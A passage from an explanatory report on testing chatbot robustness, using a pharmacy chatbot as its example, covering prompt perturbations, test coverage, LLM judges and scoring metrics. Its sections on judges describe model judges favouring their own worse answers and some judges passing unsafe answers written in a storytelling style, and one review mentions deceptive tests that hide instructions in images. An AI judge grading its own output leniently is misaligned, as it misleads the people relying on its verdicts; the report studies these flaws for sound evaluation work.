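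| Padding | Five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at each end of the text |
| Augmentation | An added persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory paraphrase |
| Paraphrasing | New vocabulary, new sentence structure or free rewording, all by GPT-4o |

Six of the benchmarks are multiple-choice: MMLU, ARC, GPQA, TruthfulQA, MathQA and LogiQA. The other two, GSM8K (maths problems) and HumanEval (programming tasks), require longer answers. The main experiments used GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and six open-weight models from the Llama and Qwen families. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 are no longer their developers' newest models.

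A change counted as meaning-preserving if the expected answer stayed the same and the question still contained everything needed to reach it. GPT-5 judged 2,400 changed questions against this definition, 100 for each combination of six benchmarks and the four riskiest word-level edits. It found that all but five (99.8%) met it. Splitting "greater than", for example, can break a logical condition, and deleting "of" or "to" can make a relation between quantities ambiguous. Three experts labelled a smaller sample, and their labels agreed with GPT-5's 94% of the time.

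The five failures came from two benchmarks and two kinds of edit. Those combinations account for at most 400 of the judged questions, so at least 1.25% of the changes there were invalid. A type of edit can therefore exceed a 1% limit on invalid changes even when the average validity is 99.8%. That average excludes the paraphrases, which people rated separately. About 98% of those ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5.

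The next table gives results for five of the eight models. Each drop is in percentage points and comes from the most damaging change in its group, averaged over the six multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Model | Original score | Word-level edits | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0% | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
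| Qwen3 32B | 81.5% | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

The paper's headline drop of about 21 percentage points comes from Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest model. Its score halved to 21.9% when quotation marks surrounded the text, which is below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The scoring program accepted only a letter inside an answer tag, so part of the drop probably came from answers in the wrong format. The drops from word-level edits are more informative because they are similar for strong and weak models. However, the default settings gave every word a 50% chance of a typo, far more than the pharmacy's clause allows.

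On the two benchmarks with longer answers, the effect of changing the prompts depended heavily on the task. Word-level edits cut Llama 3.3 70B's score on HumanEval from 47.6% to 1.8%, mainly because models copied the broken spelling into their programs. One wrote "numbe r" where the code needed "number". Such an edit probably does not preserve meaning, since a space inside a variable's name breaks a program. On GSM8K, the same model's score rose from 53.8% to 65.6% with augmented prompts.

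Romanou and colleagues also ranked the six open-weight models on each benchmark before and after each change. The order changed in 63% of cases, though a swap between two models with nearly equal scores is enough to count. Padding with line breaks or quotation marks changed the rankings most, while spaces around punctuation had little effect. A pharmacy that chooses a chatbot by its score on clean questions may therefore not get the one that handles typos best.

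### Item difficulty and prompt sensitivity

A model can get a question wrong because the question is hard or because of how someone worded it. To separate the two, Romanou and colleagues let Y be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, D the question, and P the version of the prompt. The variance of Y then has two parts:

Var(Y) = Var_D(E_P[Y | D]) + E_D[Var_P(Y | D)]

The first part is item difficulty. It takes each question's average score over all its versions and measures how much those averages differ. The second part is prompt sensitivity. It measures how much the results differ between versions of the same question, and averages this over the questions. Here is an example with four questions in four versions:

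| Question | Original | Typo | Extra spaces | Reworded | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ten of the 16 answers are correct, so the total variance is 10/16 × 6/16 = 0.234. The variance of the four questions' averages is 0.172. Only question 3's results change between versions, with a variance of 0.25, which averages to 0.0625 over the four questions. The brittleness score is this average divided by the total variance, 0.0625 / 0.234, or about 27%.

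In the experiments, this share was more than 25% for the two commercial models and roughly half for most of the open-weight ones. It exceeded half on MMLU and GPQA. Romanou and colleagues suggest that many models now have about the same level of knowledge on these two benchmarks, so they differ mainly in sensitivity to wording. Guessing could also contribute, since a model that is guessing may pick a different letter each time the prompt changes.

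A chatbot can have a high brittleness score and a low failure rate. Suppose a chatbot fails on 1 in 100 versions of every question. All its questions have the same average, so its brittleness score is 100%, although it is right 99% of the time. A chatbot that fails on every version of half the questions and on no version of the others has a brittleness score of 0%. The score can help a developer find out why a chatbot fails, but not whether it meets the pharmacy's limit.

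Each model answered each version only once, so any variation between repeated runs of the same prompt counts as prompt sensitivity. Romanou and colleagues therefore call their figure an upper bound on the effect of wording. Variation between runs could also explain some of the ranking changes. Running each unchanged prompt several times would show how much variation is due to chance.

The scores also depend on which edits are chosen, since harsher ones would raise them. Because each answer is marked only right or wrong, the scores don't reflect a change from one wrong answer to another, even though for the pharmacy one could mean a needless referral and the other an overdose.

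The small drops for paraphrases are hard to interpret. Models may cope well with rewording, but GPT-4o may also have made the questions easier by standardising their language, or the models may do better on text that a model wrote. Llama 3.1 8B scored up to 3.2 points higher on the paraphrases than on the originals. The pharmacy should therefore include rewordings written by people and compare the results with those for model-written ones.

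### Realistic changes

Quotation marks around the text harmed the performance of three of the six open-weight models more than any word-level edit did, but few customers will type five quotation marks before a question. Chang, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, looked for this kind of mismatch between test inputs and real use in research on medical language models. They searched for studies up to September 2025, found 33 that tested robustness, and asked whether a practising clinician could plausibly put each test's questions to a model during routine work.

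Of the 33 studies, 11 were judged plausible, 19 implausible and three mixed. Fifteen of the implausible studies relied on deception, such as asking a model to explain why a wrong answer was right or hiding instructions in an image. Three used input that doesn't occur in clinics, such as "[MASK]" in place of important medical terms. One swapped patients' gender. Medical experts had taken part in 19 of the 33 studies, but only eight of those were plausible, so expert involvement alone did not make a test realistic.

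A plausible question may still contain errors. Chang and colleagues allow a wrong fact if a patient could have misremembered it, but not if the test is meant to force the model to accept a falsehood. They also allow missing information if it is written as a clinic would record it, such as "not documented". The pharmacy could use similar rules to decide which changes belong in its test.

However, these rules reflect how clinicians use such models, and customers behave differently. The review classed a study of small talk in medical questions as implausible, although people often chat to pharmacists. A customer may also lie about their age to get a medicine. Chang and colleagues consider deceptive tests essential for finding technical weaknesses, but they object to using them as evidence of how a model performs in ordinary use.

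Realism raises different problems for images. *MedFM-Robust* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces 40 types of perturbation for eight kinds of medical imaging, including CT, MRI, ultrasound and X-ray. Twelve, such as blur, noise and rotation, work on any image. The other 28 imitate medical imaging faults, such as the streaks that metal causes in CT scans. Nine of the 15 perturbations that most harmed models for outlining structures in an image were of this medical kind, so a test limited to general blur and noise would have missed them.

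Cui and colleagues set the strength of each change with SSIM, a similarity score that compares local brightness, contrast and structure and equals 1 for identical images. A program adjusts each change until its score falls in one of five bands, from 0.90–0.98 for the mildest to 0.50–0.59 for the most severe. This puts blur and metal streaks on a common scale, but SSIM, like edit distance, does not measure how much a change matters. A small shadow over a tumour barely lowers the score but can hide the evidence needed for a diagnosis, while a change in contrast across the whole image can lower the score and leave the tumour visible.

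The paper does not report whether clinicians checked that the altered images still support the original answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 67% of questions correctly on clean images, and its accuracy fell by 36 points on altered ones. Some of that drop may come from images that no radiologist could read. Some changes also require a new reference answer. For example, rotating a scan moves the tumour, so the reference answer to a question about its position must change too.

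### Coverage without a natural list of cases

Coverage is the share of a stated list of cases that a test set includes. For conventional software, the list might be the lines of a program, and a tool can count how many of them the tests run. The pharmacy can likewise count how many of its 400 questions a test set includes, but no list exists of everything a customer might ask. There are about 10⁸⁰ possible strings of just 56 letters and spaces, and no formula separates the sensible questions from the gibberish. A claim of "90% coverage" is therefore meaningful only if it specifies the list of cases.

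One way to make a list is to divide the inputs into equivalence classes, groups that the requirement treats alike, and test a few inputs from each. Features of the question define these classes better than similar wording, which can't separate them because a series of small changes can turn "two tablets" into "several". The pharmacy might sort questions by medicine, by whether the dose is below, at or above the limit, and by whether the customer takes a blood thinner. Each question then belongs to exactly one class, and the pharmacy can choose totals close to the limit, such as seven, eight or nine tablets.

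In *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems*, Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues (2026) propose a format that suits test inputs. They turn a broad concept into patterns, which are sentences with slots, and list the values each slot can take. They developed it to describe model outputs, such as hateful text, but a question can have the same form: "Can [customer] take [dose] of [medicine] with [other medicine]?" They also warn that it may be impossible to map the full range of relevant cases.

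Equivalence classes come from the requirement, so the chatbot may not treat all the questions in a class alike. It could answer one question about nine tablets correctly and fail on another that is worded differently. Each class therefore needs several questions, preferably with randomly chosen wording.

Ten medicines, six kinds of change, five customer circumstances, four question types and three lengths give 3,600 classes. Combinatorial selection reduces the number of questions needed by requiring only that every pair of values appears together in at least one question. Ten medicines and six kinds of change form 60 pairs, so the set needs at least 60 questions, and a good selection usually needs few more. This set would include a question about ibuprofen with typos, and a question about ibuprofen from a customer who takes a blood thinner, but it might not include a question that combines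 all three. Covering every combination of medicine, change and circumstance would take at least 300 questions.

When Romanou and colleagues applied two edits in succession to MMLU questions, the accuracy of Qwen3 8B fell by up to about 45%, far more than with either edit alone. The order of the edits also affected accuracy. A test set built to the pharmacy's clause, with one change per question, would miss such failures.

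A set chosen for coverage can't directly estimate how often customers receive bad advice, because it includes rare combinations as often as common ones. The pharmacy still needs the random draws specified in the clause to check its 1% limit, but it can use the coverage set to look for gaps. It can also draw at random within each class and weight each class's results by how often customers ask that kind of question.

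### Generating tests from written intent

Making the classes and questions by hand takes time. Microsoft's *Turn specs into evals for any agent with ASSERT* presents ASSERT, an open-source tool that automates much of the work. A developer describes the intended behaviour in ordinary language, and ASSERT uses the method of Agarwal and colleagues to turn the description into an explicit specification and then an editable list of acceptable and unacceptable behaviours. The developer also names the dimensions to vary, such as the type of customer or task, and ASSERT writes test cases spread across them. It then runs the cases, records the system's answers and intermediate steps, and uses an automated judge to decide which behaviours broke the rules.

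The editing step is important because a specification the pharmacists find unclear would be a poor basis for hundreds of generated questions. Agarwal and colleagues had experts assess two specifications from their more elaborate method, which uses several AI agents. The experts gave them 4 out of 5 for completeness but only 1 out of 5 for clarity, though each specification had just one reviewer.

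Microsoft compared ASSERT with a simpler in-house generator on three models and five behaviours, including unsafe health guidance. ASSERT covered about 1.2 times as much of the intended behaviour and produced about 1.5 times as many cases in which a model did something worth inspecting. About half as many of its cases drew the same behaviour from every model, and such cases can't distinguish good models from bad ones. These results favour the extra step of writing an explicit specification. The announcement gives no absolute coverage figures, so a factor of 1.2 could mean 60% instead of 50%, or 24% instead of 20%.

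Subject experts reviewed 15 of the generated test sets and found them generally well aligned with the intended policies. Microsoft also compared the automated judges with people on more than ten behaviours. The judges typically agreed with people in 80–90% of cases, while people agreed with each other in about 90%. The judges may be good enough for finding faults, but they are too imprecise to establish a failure rate below 1%.

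For the pharmacy, ASSERT would be most useful for finding questions missing from the list of 400. Its cases differ in many ways at once, so comparing its misspelt questions with its clean ones would not isolate the effect of spelling. The pharmacy could instead take clean questions from ASSERT, have pharmacists write the reference answers, and then apply typos and rewordings to each question. Microsoft warns that vague specifications still produce vague tests, that artificial conversations can miss failures that appear only in real use, and that developers should not treat the results as a certificate of compliance.

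## Judging whether an output is still acceptable

If a customer asks the pharmacy chatbot whether two paracetamol tablets every 6 hours is safe, the chatbot can word a correct reply in thousands of ways. No reference sheet can list them all, so the pharmacy needs a way to judge whether an unfamiliar reply is acceptable. Software engineers call this difficulty the oracle problem. It hardly arises for a calculator, because 7 × 8 has only one right answer.

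### Comparing an output with a reference

Exact match passes an output only if it is identical to a stored answer. That suits multiple-choice questions, where the output is one letter, but it would fail almost every correct reply from the chatbot.

An executable check runs a program to test a property of the output. For a programming task, the tester runs the model's code on sample inputs and compares the results, so two solutions can pass even if their code is completely different. The pharmacy could have a program extract the dose, interval and daily maximum from each reply and compare them with the reference sheet. The program would have to treat "two 500s" and "a gram" as the same dose, and it couldn't check whether a customer would understand the warnings. The chatbot could instead return the three numbers in fixed fields next to its reply. These would be easy to check, but customers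 read the reply, which might contradict the fields.

Overlap scores count the words that an output shares with a reference text. The best-known ones, BLEU and ROUGE, also count short runs of words, but a simpler version shows the problem:

score = 2 × shared words / (words in the reply + words in the reference)

Suppose the reference is "You can take two 500 mg tablets every 6 hours."

| Reply | Shared words | Score | Safe? |
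|---|---|---|---|
| You can take two 500 mg tablets every 3 hours. | 9 | 0.90 | No, it allows 8 grams a day |
| Yes, that's fine: 1 g four times a day, at least 6 hours apart. | 2 | 0.17 | Yes |

If the pass mark is low enough for the safe reply to pass, the dangerous reply passes too. Embedding similarity compares meanings instead of words, so it would probably give the safe reply a higher score. But it would probably give the dangerous reply a high score too, and Alkaeed and colleagues avoided embeddings because of this weakness.

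Pictures rarely have a reference. Raunak and colleagues give an example from DALL-E, an early OpenAI image generator. The prompt asked for a cheetah playing the tabla, a pair of Indian hand drums, on stage before a cheering crowd on a rainy day. One picture was plausible, but another broke the basic rule that what appears in the picture should have some support in the prompt. Raunak and colleagues suggest running an object detector, which names the things in a picture, and flagging any object the prompt doesn't mention.

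This check would have to allow for objects that are reasonable but not mentioned in the prompt, such as umbrellas on a rainy day. It would pass a picture of a cheetah asleep beside the drums, because the detector identifies objects but not what they are doing. A second check would have to look for missing objects. As with text, the program should compare each picture with the original prompt. Otherwise, it would flag a correct picture of a cheetah when the user typed "cheetha".

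### Comparing two outputs with each other

A metamorphic relation is a rule that links the outputs for two related inputs. It lets a tester find errors without knowing the right answer to either question. The second and third kinds of test in CheckList, which require an answer to stay the same or to change in an expected direction, have this form. The pharmacy could use relations such as these:

| Change to the question | Relation between the two replies |
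|---|---|
| "Paracetamol" loses a letter | The dose, interval and daily maximum stay the same |
| "Every 6 hours" becomes "every 3 hours" | Approval becomes refusal |
| The customer has already taken one more tablet | The number still allowed doesn't rise |
| The customer adds that they take a blood thinner | No warning disappears |

These rules work on questions that no pharmacist has answered in advance, so they are useful for searching large numbers of logged questions. However, a chatbot satisfies the first rule if it recommends 8 grams a day both with and without the typo. When a pair breaks a rule, someone still has to find out which reply is wrong.

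Random variation between runs can also look like an effect of the typos. If a chatbot gives a wrong dose in 1% of its replies regardless of spelling, exactly one reply will be wrong in about 2% of pairs, which breaks the first rule. The pharmacy should therefore subtract the rate at which two replies to the unchanged question disagree.

### SpecEval

Neither a program nor a metamorphic relation can decide whether a reply is clear or suitably cautious, so testers often use an automated judge. *SpecEval* uses language models both to write and to grade tests of behaviour rules published by OpenAI (46 statements), Anthropic (49) and Google (23).

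GPT-4.1 wrote the prompts in three rounds. For a statement such as "be rationally optimistic", it invented scenarios, including a student who has failed an exam and wants encouragement. It then wrote prompts for each scenario, answered them, and scored its own answers from 1 to 5. Later rounds used these scores to choose more scenarios. The researchers kept 20 prompts per statement, 2,360 in total, chosen to cover the whole range of scores.

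Sixteen models from six developers answered the prompts, and three models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash) judged whether each answer complied. Newer models have since superseded all three judges. The main measure was how often a developer's model followed the developer's own rules, according to its own judge. The paper treats this as a minimum standard for developers to meet. Anthropic scored 81.6%, OpenAI 75.9% and Google 64%.

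These scores can't be used to rank the developers, because the rules, prompts and judge differed for each one. The researchers also added wording and examples to the Anthropic and Google statements, which were less detailed than OpenAI's, so they partly tested those models against their own interpretation. The scores also can't be used to estimate how often the models break their rules in ordinary use, because the search selected prompts based on GPT-4.1's performance on them.

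When the same model writes and grades the tests, the scores can't show whether it misunderstood a requirement. If GPT-4.1 misunderstands a statement, it writes prompts for the wrong rule and then grades the answers by that rule. Microsoft's ASSERT also uses models for both steps, although its users can edit the list of behaviours in between. Additional judges help only if they don't share the error. In *SpecEval*, scores averaged over the three judges were close to the main scores, but the judges sometimes agreed on a questionable verdict.

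One prompt described a friend lying unconscious beside a pool and asked for CPR instructions. Three models gave them, and all three judges marked the answers non-compliant. OpenAI's rule required the assistant to prevent imminent harm, but also to give only generic advice and state that it lacks expertise. The paper attributes these verdicts to both the wording of the rule and the judges' narrow reading of it. In the pharmacy, a judge could similarly fail a reply that tells a customer to call an ambulance after an overdose, because the reference sheet lists only doses and warnings.

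Gemini 2.0 Flash was the most lenient judge and GPT-4.1 the strictest. Two judges' scores for the same model and rules could differ by more than 9 points, which is more than nine times the pharmacy's failure limit.

### How often judges are wrong

To measure a judge's error rates, a tester needs outputs whose correct verdicts are known. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) produced them by planting errors in runs of AI agents that look up test results and order medicines in electronic health records. From 193 correct runs, Ghafouri made 416 copies with one error each, such as a tenfold dose, a swapped unit or a skipped laboratory test. Another 60 copies had harmless edits, such as an extra zero after a decimal.

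Six open-weight models judged every run with different amounts of information. The table gives results for judges told to examine each step. "Discrimination" is the share of faulty runs a judge flagged minus the share of their correct originals it flagged, so a judge that flags everything scores zero.

| What the judge saw | Discrimination, for errors that left the final answer unchanged | Correct runs flagged |
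|---|---|---|
| The task and final answer | −0.01 | 54% |
| The agent's actions as well | 0.46 | 39% |
| The health record's responses as well | 0.81 | 7% |
| The agent's reasoning as well | 0.81 | 6% |

The first result was inevitable because the judges received the same text for the faulty run and the correct one. They also flagged more than half of the correct runs, apparently because they had too little evidence to confirm the answers. A judge of dosage advice should therefore have the pharmacy's reference sheet rather than rely on its own knowledge of medicines.

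Adding the agent's reasoning made it harder for the judges to detect misreported values, which were already the hardest errors to catch. MedGemma, a medically trained version of the general model Gemma, performed worse than Gemma and was the only judge to miss potentially dangerous overdoses.

Together, the judges and a rule-based checker with access to the full health record caught 97% of the planted errors. The checker's rules covered much the same kinds of error that Ghafouri had planted, so it would probably catch fewer unexpected ones. The result still supports using a program for numbers and a judge for everything else.

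A judge can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025), a clinician checked a system that reviews patients' prescriptions, a task similar to checking a chatbot's advice. The system flagged all 206 patients who had a significant problem and wrongly flagged 12 of the 71 who had none, but it identified every issue correctly for only 121 of the 206. If a judge rejects a reply that recommends an overdose only because it lacks a disclaimer, the failure count is right, but the developer may add the disclaimer and leave the dose unchanged.

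### Changes that should not affect the verdict

Testers can apply metamorphic relations to the judge itself. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, present a tool that either rewrites an output to break the rules, which should change the judge's verdict, or alters only its layout, wording or length, which should not. They tried it on four judges, with 10 to 16 items per test. When they edited records of AI agents at work, Claude Opus 4.5 caught 11 of 16 violations and wrongly flagged 1 of 16 compliant records. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 14 but wrongly flagged 4. These figures are rough because there were so few items, but they show how a lenient judge can miss more violations while a strict one wrongly flags more compliant records.

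On two of the three benchmarks with layout tests, the judges did worst when only spacing or indentation had changed. Tone can also affect their verdicts. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) used a model to rewrite the same answers in different styles. A storytelling style made some judges more likely to pass unsafe answers, although it had almost no effect on people's judgments.

A judge's verdicts can also vary with the wording of its instructions. *JudgeSense* (2026) tested 25 judges on 880 items and compared their verdicts under reworded instructions with their verdicts when the same instructions were repeated. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, by 0.181 for grading on a scale and by no more than 0.057 for the others. A pharmacy that uses a judge should therefore finalize the judge's instructions before the test, and preferably ask for a pass or fail instead of a grade.

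The pharmacy's tone clause requires comparing two replies, which introduces a bias towards the reply in one position. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), MiniMax-M2.7 changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places. The pharmacy can run each comparison in both orders and send any pair with conflicting verdicts to a person.

Such biases also vary by language. *BabelJudge* (2026) found that the small model Qwen2.5-7B had a length-bias score of 0.075 in English and 0.250 in Hindi. In Swahili, its verdict stayed the same in only 48% of cases when the answers swapped places. A stronger judge may do better, but a pharmacy with Spanish-speaking customers can't assume that error rates measured in English hold in Spanish.

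### Judges grading their own outputs

Several studies found that judges favour their own answers. This bias is hard to measure because a strong model's own answer may actually be better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) therefore used tasks with known answers. Judges still favoured their own wrong answers, particularly on questions they were bad at. Longer reasoning before the verdict reduced the bias.

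A judge that can't answer a question may also be unable to grade it, so it might choose its own wrong answer by guessing. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) controlled for this. When a judge had given a worse answer than some rival, they found another model that had also done worse than that rival on the same question, and measured whether the judge voted for its own poor answer more often than for the other model's. They repeated four earlier studies this way, using 16 models and nine datasets, and found that the judges' uncertainty explained an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference.

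Some bias remained, and the control changed which models appeared to have it. These are results for one family of judges on AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests:

| Judge | Average probability of voting for its own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 49.8% | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37.6% | 4.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 24.9% | 9.2 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 22.3% | 11.9 |

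The smallest judge was close to guessing, so it chose its own worse answer about half the time and another model's worse answer just as often. The largest made fewer mistakes, but those mistakes favoured its own answers. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) concluded that larger models tend to show less self-preference, and without the control these figures would seem to support that. The evidence that larger judges are fairer is therefore weaker than it looks. On AlpacaEval, though, the control also depends on judges, because other language models decided which answers were worse.

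Roytburg and colleagues also found little evidence that reasoning before the verdict reduces the bias once the control is in place. The judges in these studies compared pairs of answers, but two of the judges in *SpecEval* also slightly favoured their own outputs in pass-or-fail grading. The pharmacy can lower the risk by choosing a judge from a different developer than the chatbot's and checking its verdicts against pharmacists'.

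### Human raters

People provide the standard against which researchers measure judges, but they disagree too. Researchers often report agreement as Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which two raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater passes an item. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the raters agree no more often than they would by chance.

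*SpecEval* asked three paid online workers to rate 60 answers. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.23, 0.01 and −0.02 for the three pairs of workers. The paper attributes these low values to the large majority of compliant answers. Kappa is known to be low in some cases where one rating is much more common than the other, even if raters usually agree. For example, if two pharmacists each reject 2 of 100 replies, with no reply rejected by both, they agree on 96% of the replies. Their kappa is still about −0.02, because two people who each rejected 2% at random would agree about as often.

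On average, each worker agreed with the three automated judges at least as well as with the other workers. The paper presents this as support for the judges, but the support is weak because agreeing with people who barely agree with each other doesn't make a judge accurate. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* reports a more informative comparison on a dataset where the best judge's kappa was 0.620 and the human figure was 0.562.

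The few replies that somebody rejects matter most to the pharmacy. It should have two pharmacists grade independently, then calculate what share of the replies rejected by either were rejected by both. If that share is low, the reference sheet probably needs clearer rules before anyone measures a judge against it.

### How judge errors distort a failure rate

Let p be the true share of unacceptable replies. The judge flags a share s of the unacceptable replies and, by mistake, a share f of the acceptable ones. The share of all replies that it flags is then

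q = ps + (1 − p)f

Take a chatbot with a true failure rate of 1%, and a judge with s = 90% and f = 2%. For 10,000 replies, the formula gives:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable replies | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Acceptable replies | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| All replies | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

The judge flags about 2.9% of outputs as failures, and more than two-thirds of those flags are false alarms. It would flag 2% of outputs even from a flawless chatbot, so no chatbot could meet the pharmacy's 1% limit under this judge.

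A lenient judge causes the opposite error. Suppose the true failure rate is 1.5%, and the judge has s = 50% and f = 0.1%. Of 10,000 replies, it flags 75 of the 150 unacceptable ones and about 10 acceptable ones. The measured failure rate is 0.85%, so a chatbot that breaks the limit appears to meet it.

If s and f are known, the first formula can be rearranged to recover the true rate:

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

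For the first judge, this gives (2.88% − 2%) / (90% − 2%) = 1%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) identifies this correction as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978 and was developed to estimate how common a condition is from an imperfect test. The formula requires s to be larger than f, since a judge provides no information if it flags good and bad replies equally often.

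*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) also shows that, in the notation used here, the judge overstates the failure rate when p is below f / (1 − s + f) and understates it when p is above that value. For the first judge, this threshold is about 17%. Most safety limits are far lower, so false alarms usually matter more than missed failures unless f is very small.

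People have to estimate s and f by grading a sample of replies that the judge has also graded. A small error in f can reverse the result. If the pharmacy estimated f as 1.5% instead of 2%, the corrected failure rate would be about 1.6%. If it estimated 2.5%, the rate would be about 0.4%. Confidence bounds have to include the uncertainty in s and f as well as the uncertainty from the test itself.

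*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether two comments on a scientific paper were similar, and checked its decisions on 164 pairs. GPT-5.4 recognised 61 of the 70 similar pairs and wrongly matched 3 of the other 94, so f was about 3.2%. With only 94 pairs, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from below 1% to about 9%, so the pharmacy would need a much larger sample to check a 1% limit.

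Lee and colleagues tested the correction on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. It reduced the error in the estimated win rates of all six models, and the 95% intervals contained the true rate in 95–99% of trials. But the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, which may be acceptable for a win rate near 50% but is useless for a failure rate near 1%.

They also asked when a corrected judge gives a more precise estimate than the human grades alone. If the judge is equally accurate on good and bad replies and the failure rate is 1%, their formula implies that the judge must be right slightly more than 99% of the time. With a less accurate judge, the pharmacy would do better to have pharmacists grade a random sample and calculate the failure rate from their grades.

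Estimating s is also difficult because real failures are rare. At a failure rate of 1%, people would have to grade about 10,000 replies to find 100. Planting errors, as Ghafouri did, takes much less work. A pharmacist could take good replies and change a dose or delete a warning. However, planted errors may be easier to spot than the ones the chatbot makes, so the pharmacy should also include every real failure it finds.

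### Measuring the judge on perturbed questions

The correction assumes that s and f are the same in the graded sample as in the test. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that it can make the estimate worse when they differ. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at grading Gemma's answers, with an s − f of only 0.09 compared with 0.38 for Qwen's. Its uncorrected verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Applying the same correction to both models widened that gap to 33 points, because dividing by a small s − f magnifies any mismatch. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) also found that a safety judge's accuracy depended on which model had written the answers.

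Typos can have a similar effect even when the chatbot and the judge stay the same. The judge may misread a misspelt question. The chatbot may also reply differently, for example by asking what the customer meant or adding more caveats, and such changes in style can affect the verdict. The table shows what happens if the pharmacy measures s and f only on clean questions and uses them to correct every result:

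| Questions | True failure rate | s | f | Judge reports | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1% | 90% | 2% | 2.9% | 1.0% |
| Misspelt, with more false alarms | 1% | 90% | 4% | 4.9% | 3.3% |
| Misspelt, with more missed failures | 2% | 45% | 2% | 2.9% | 1.0% |

In the second row, typos have no effect on the chatbot, but the corrected result suggests that they more than triple its failures. In the third, typos double the failures, but the result shows no change.

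The pharmacy can remove part of the problem by showing the judge only the original question. The replies may still differ in style, so pharmacists also need to grade separate samples of replies to clean, misspelt and reworded questions, and estimate s and f for each sample.

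## Combining many results into one robustness score

A test of the pharmacy chatbot can produce thousands of verdicts, one for each answer. The metric used to combine them matters because two metrics can rank the same chatbots in opposite orders.

Suppose the pharmacy takes N questions, writes J changed versions of each, and runs every version several times. Let pᵢⱼ be the share of runs that pass on version j of question i, with j = 0 for the original question. The average for version j over all questions is mⱼ = (1/N) Σᵢ pᵢⱼ, and the baseline is B = m₀. The other metrics use only the changed versions, numbered 1 to J.

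| Metric | Formula | Wording of a requirement it can check |
|---|---|---|
| Mean pass rate | M = (1/J) Σⱼ mⱼ | On average, 99% of answers to changed questions pass |
| Drop from the baseline | B − M | Changes lower the pass rate by at most 1 point |
| Ratio to the baseline | M / B | The chatbot keeps at least 99% of its original pass rate |
| Spread across variants | maxⱼ mⱼ − minⱼ mⱼ | Pass rates for different kinds of change lie within 2 points of each other |
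| Worst variant | minⱼ mⱼ | For every kind of change, 99% of answers pass |
| Worst variant of each question | (1/N) Σᵢ minⱼ pᵢⱼ | With the least favourable wording of each question, 95% of answers pass |
| Worst subgroup | the lowest M in any group | For every group of customers, 99% of answers pass |

The pharmacy's clause limits failures for typos and for rewordings separately, so the robustness score should be the lower of the two pass rates. A chatbot that passes on 99.8% of misspelt questions and 98.4% of reworded ones averages 99.1%. That would meet a 99% requirement on the average, but the result for reworded questions breaks the clause.

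The spread and the worst variant make sense only if version j is the same kind of change for every question. Ten free rewordings don't meet this condition, since the seventh rewording of one question has nothing in common with the seventh rewording of another. The pharmacy can instead use the score on the worst wording of each question.

Scores based on a minimum are also sensitive to chance. Suppose the pharmacy grades 50 answers for each of ten customer groups, and the true pass rate is 99% in all of them. There is about a 61% chance that at least one group will have two or more failures, and so a measured pass rate of 96% or less. The pharmacy should therefore choose a few groups in advance and collect a large sample for each.

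### Small drops from a poor baseline

The drop and the ratio measure only change, so a poor chatbot can score well on both, as chatbot B does here:

| Chatbot | Original | Misspelt | Drop | Ratio of pass rates | Ratio of failure rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99.5% | 98.5% | 1.0 point | 0.990 | 3.0 |
| B | 60.0% | 59.7% | 0.3 points | 0.995 | 1.01 |

Chatbot B looks more robust on all three comparisons, although it gives unacceptable advice to four customers in ten. It already fails so often that typos add few failures. A requirement that uses a drop or a ratio therefore also needs a minimum pass rate.

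The ratio can also make a large increase in risk look small when pass rates are close to 100%. Chatbot A's ratio is 0.990, even though typos triple the risk to a customer. In such cases, the ratio of failure rates shows the increase more clearly.

Guessing can also make a ratio look too good. If typos reduce a model's score on a four-option test from 35% to 30%, the model keeps 86% of its score but loses half of its 10-point advantage over random guessing.

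### pass@k and pass^k

Two more metrics describe repeated attempts at the same task. If a model passes a task with probability p and its attempts are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

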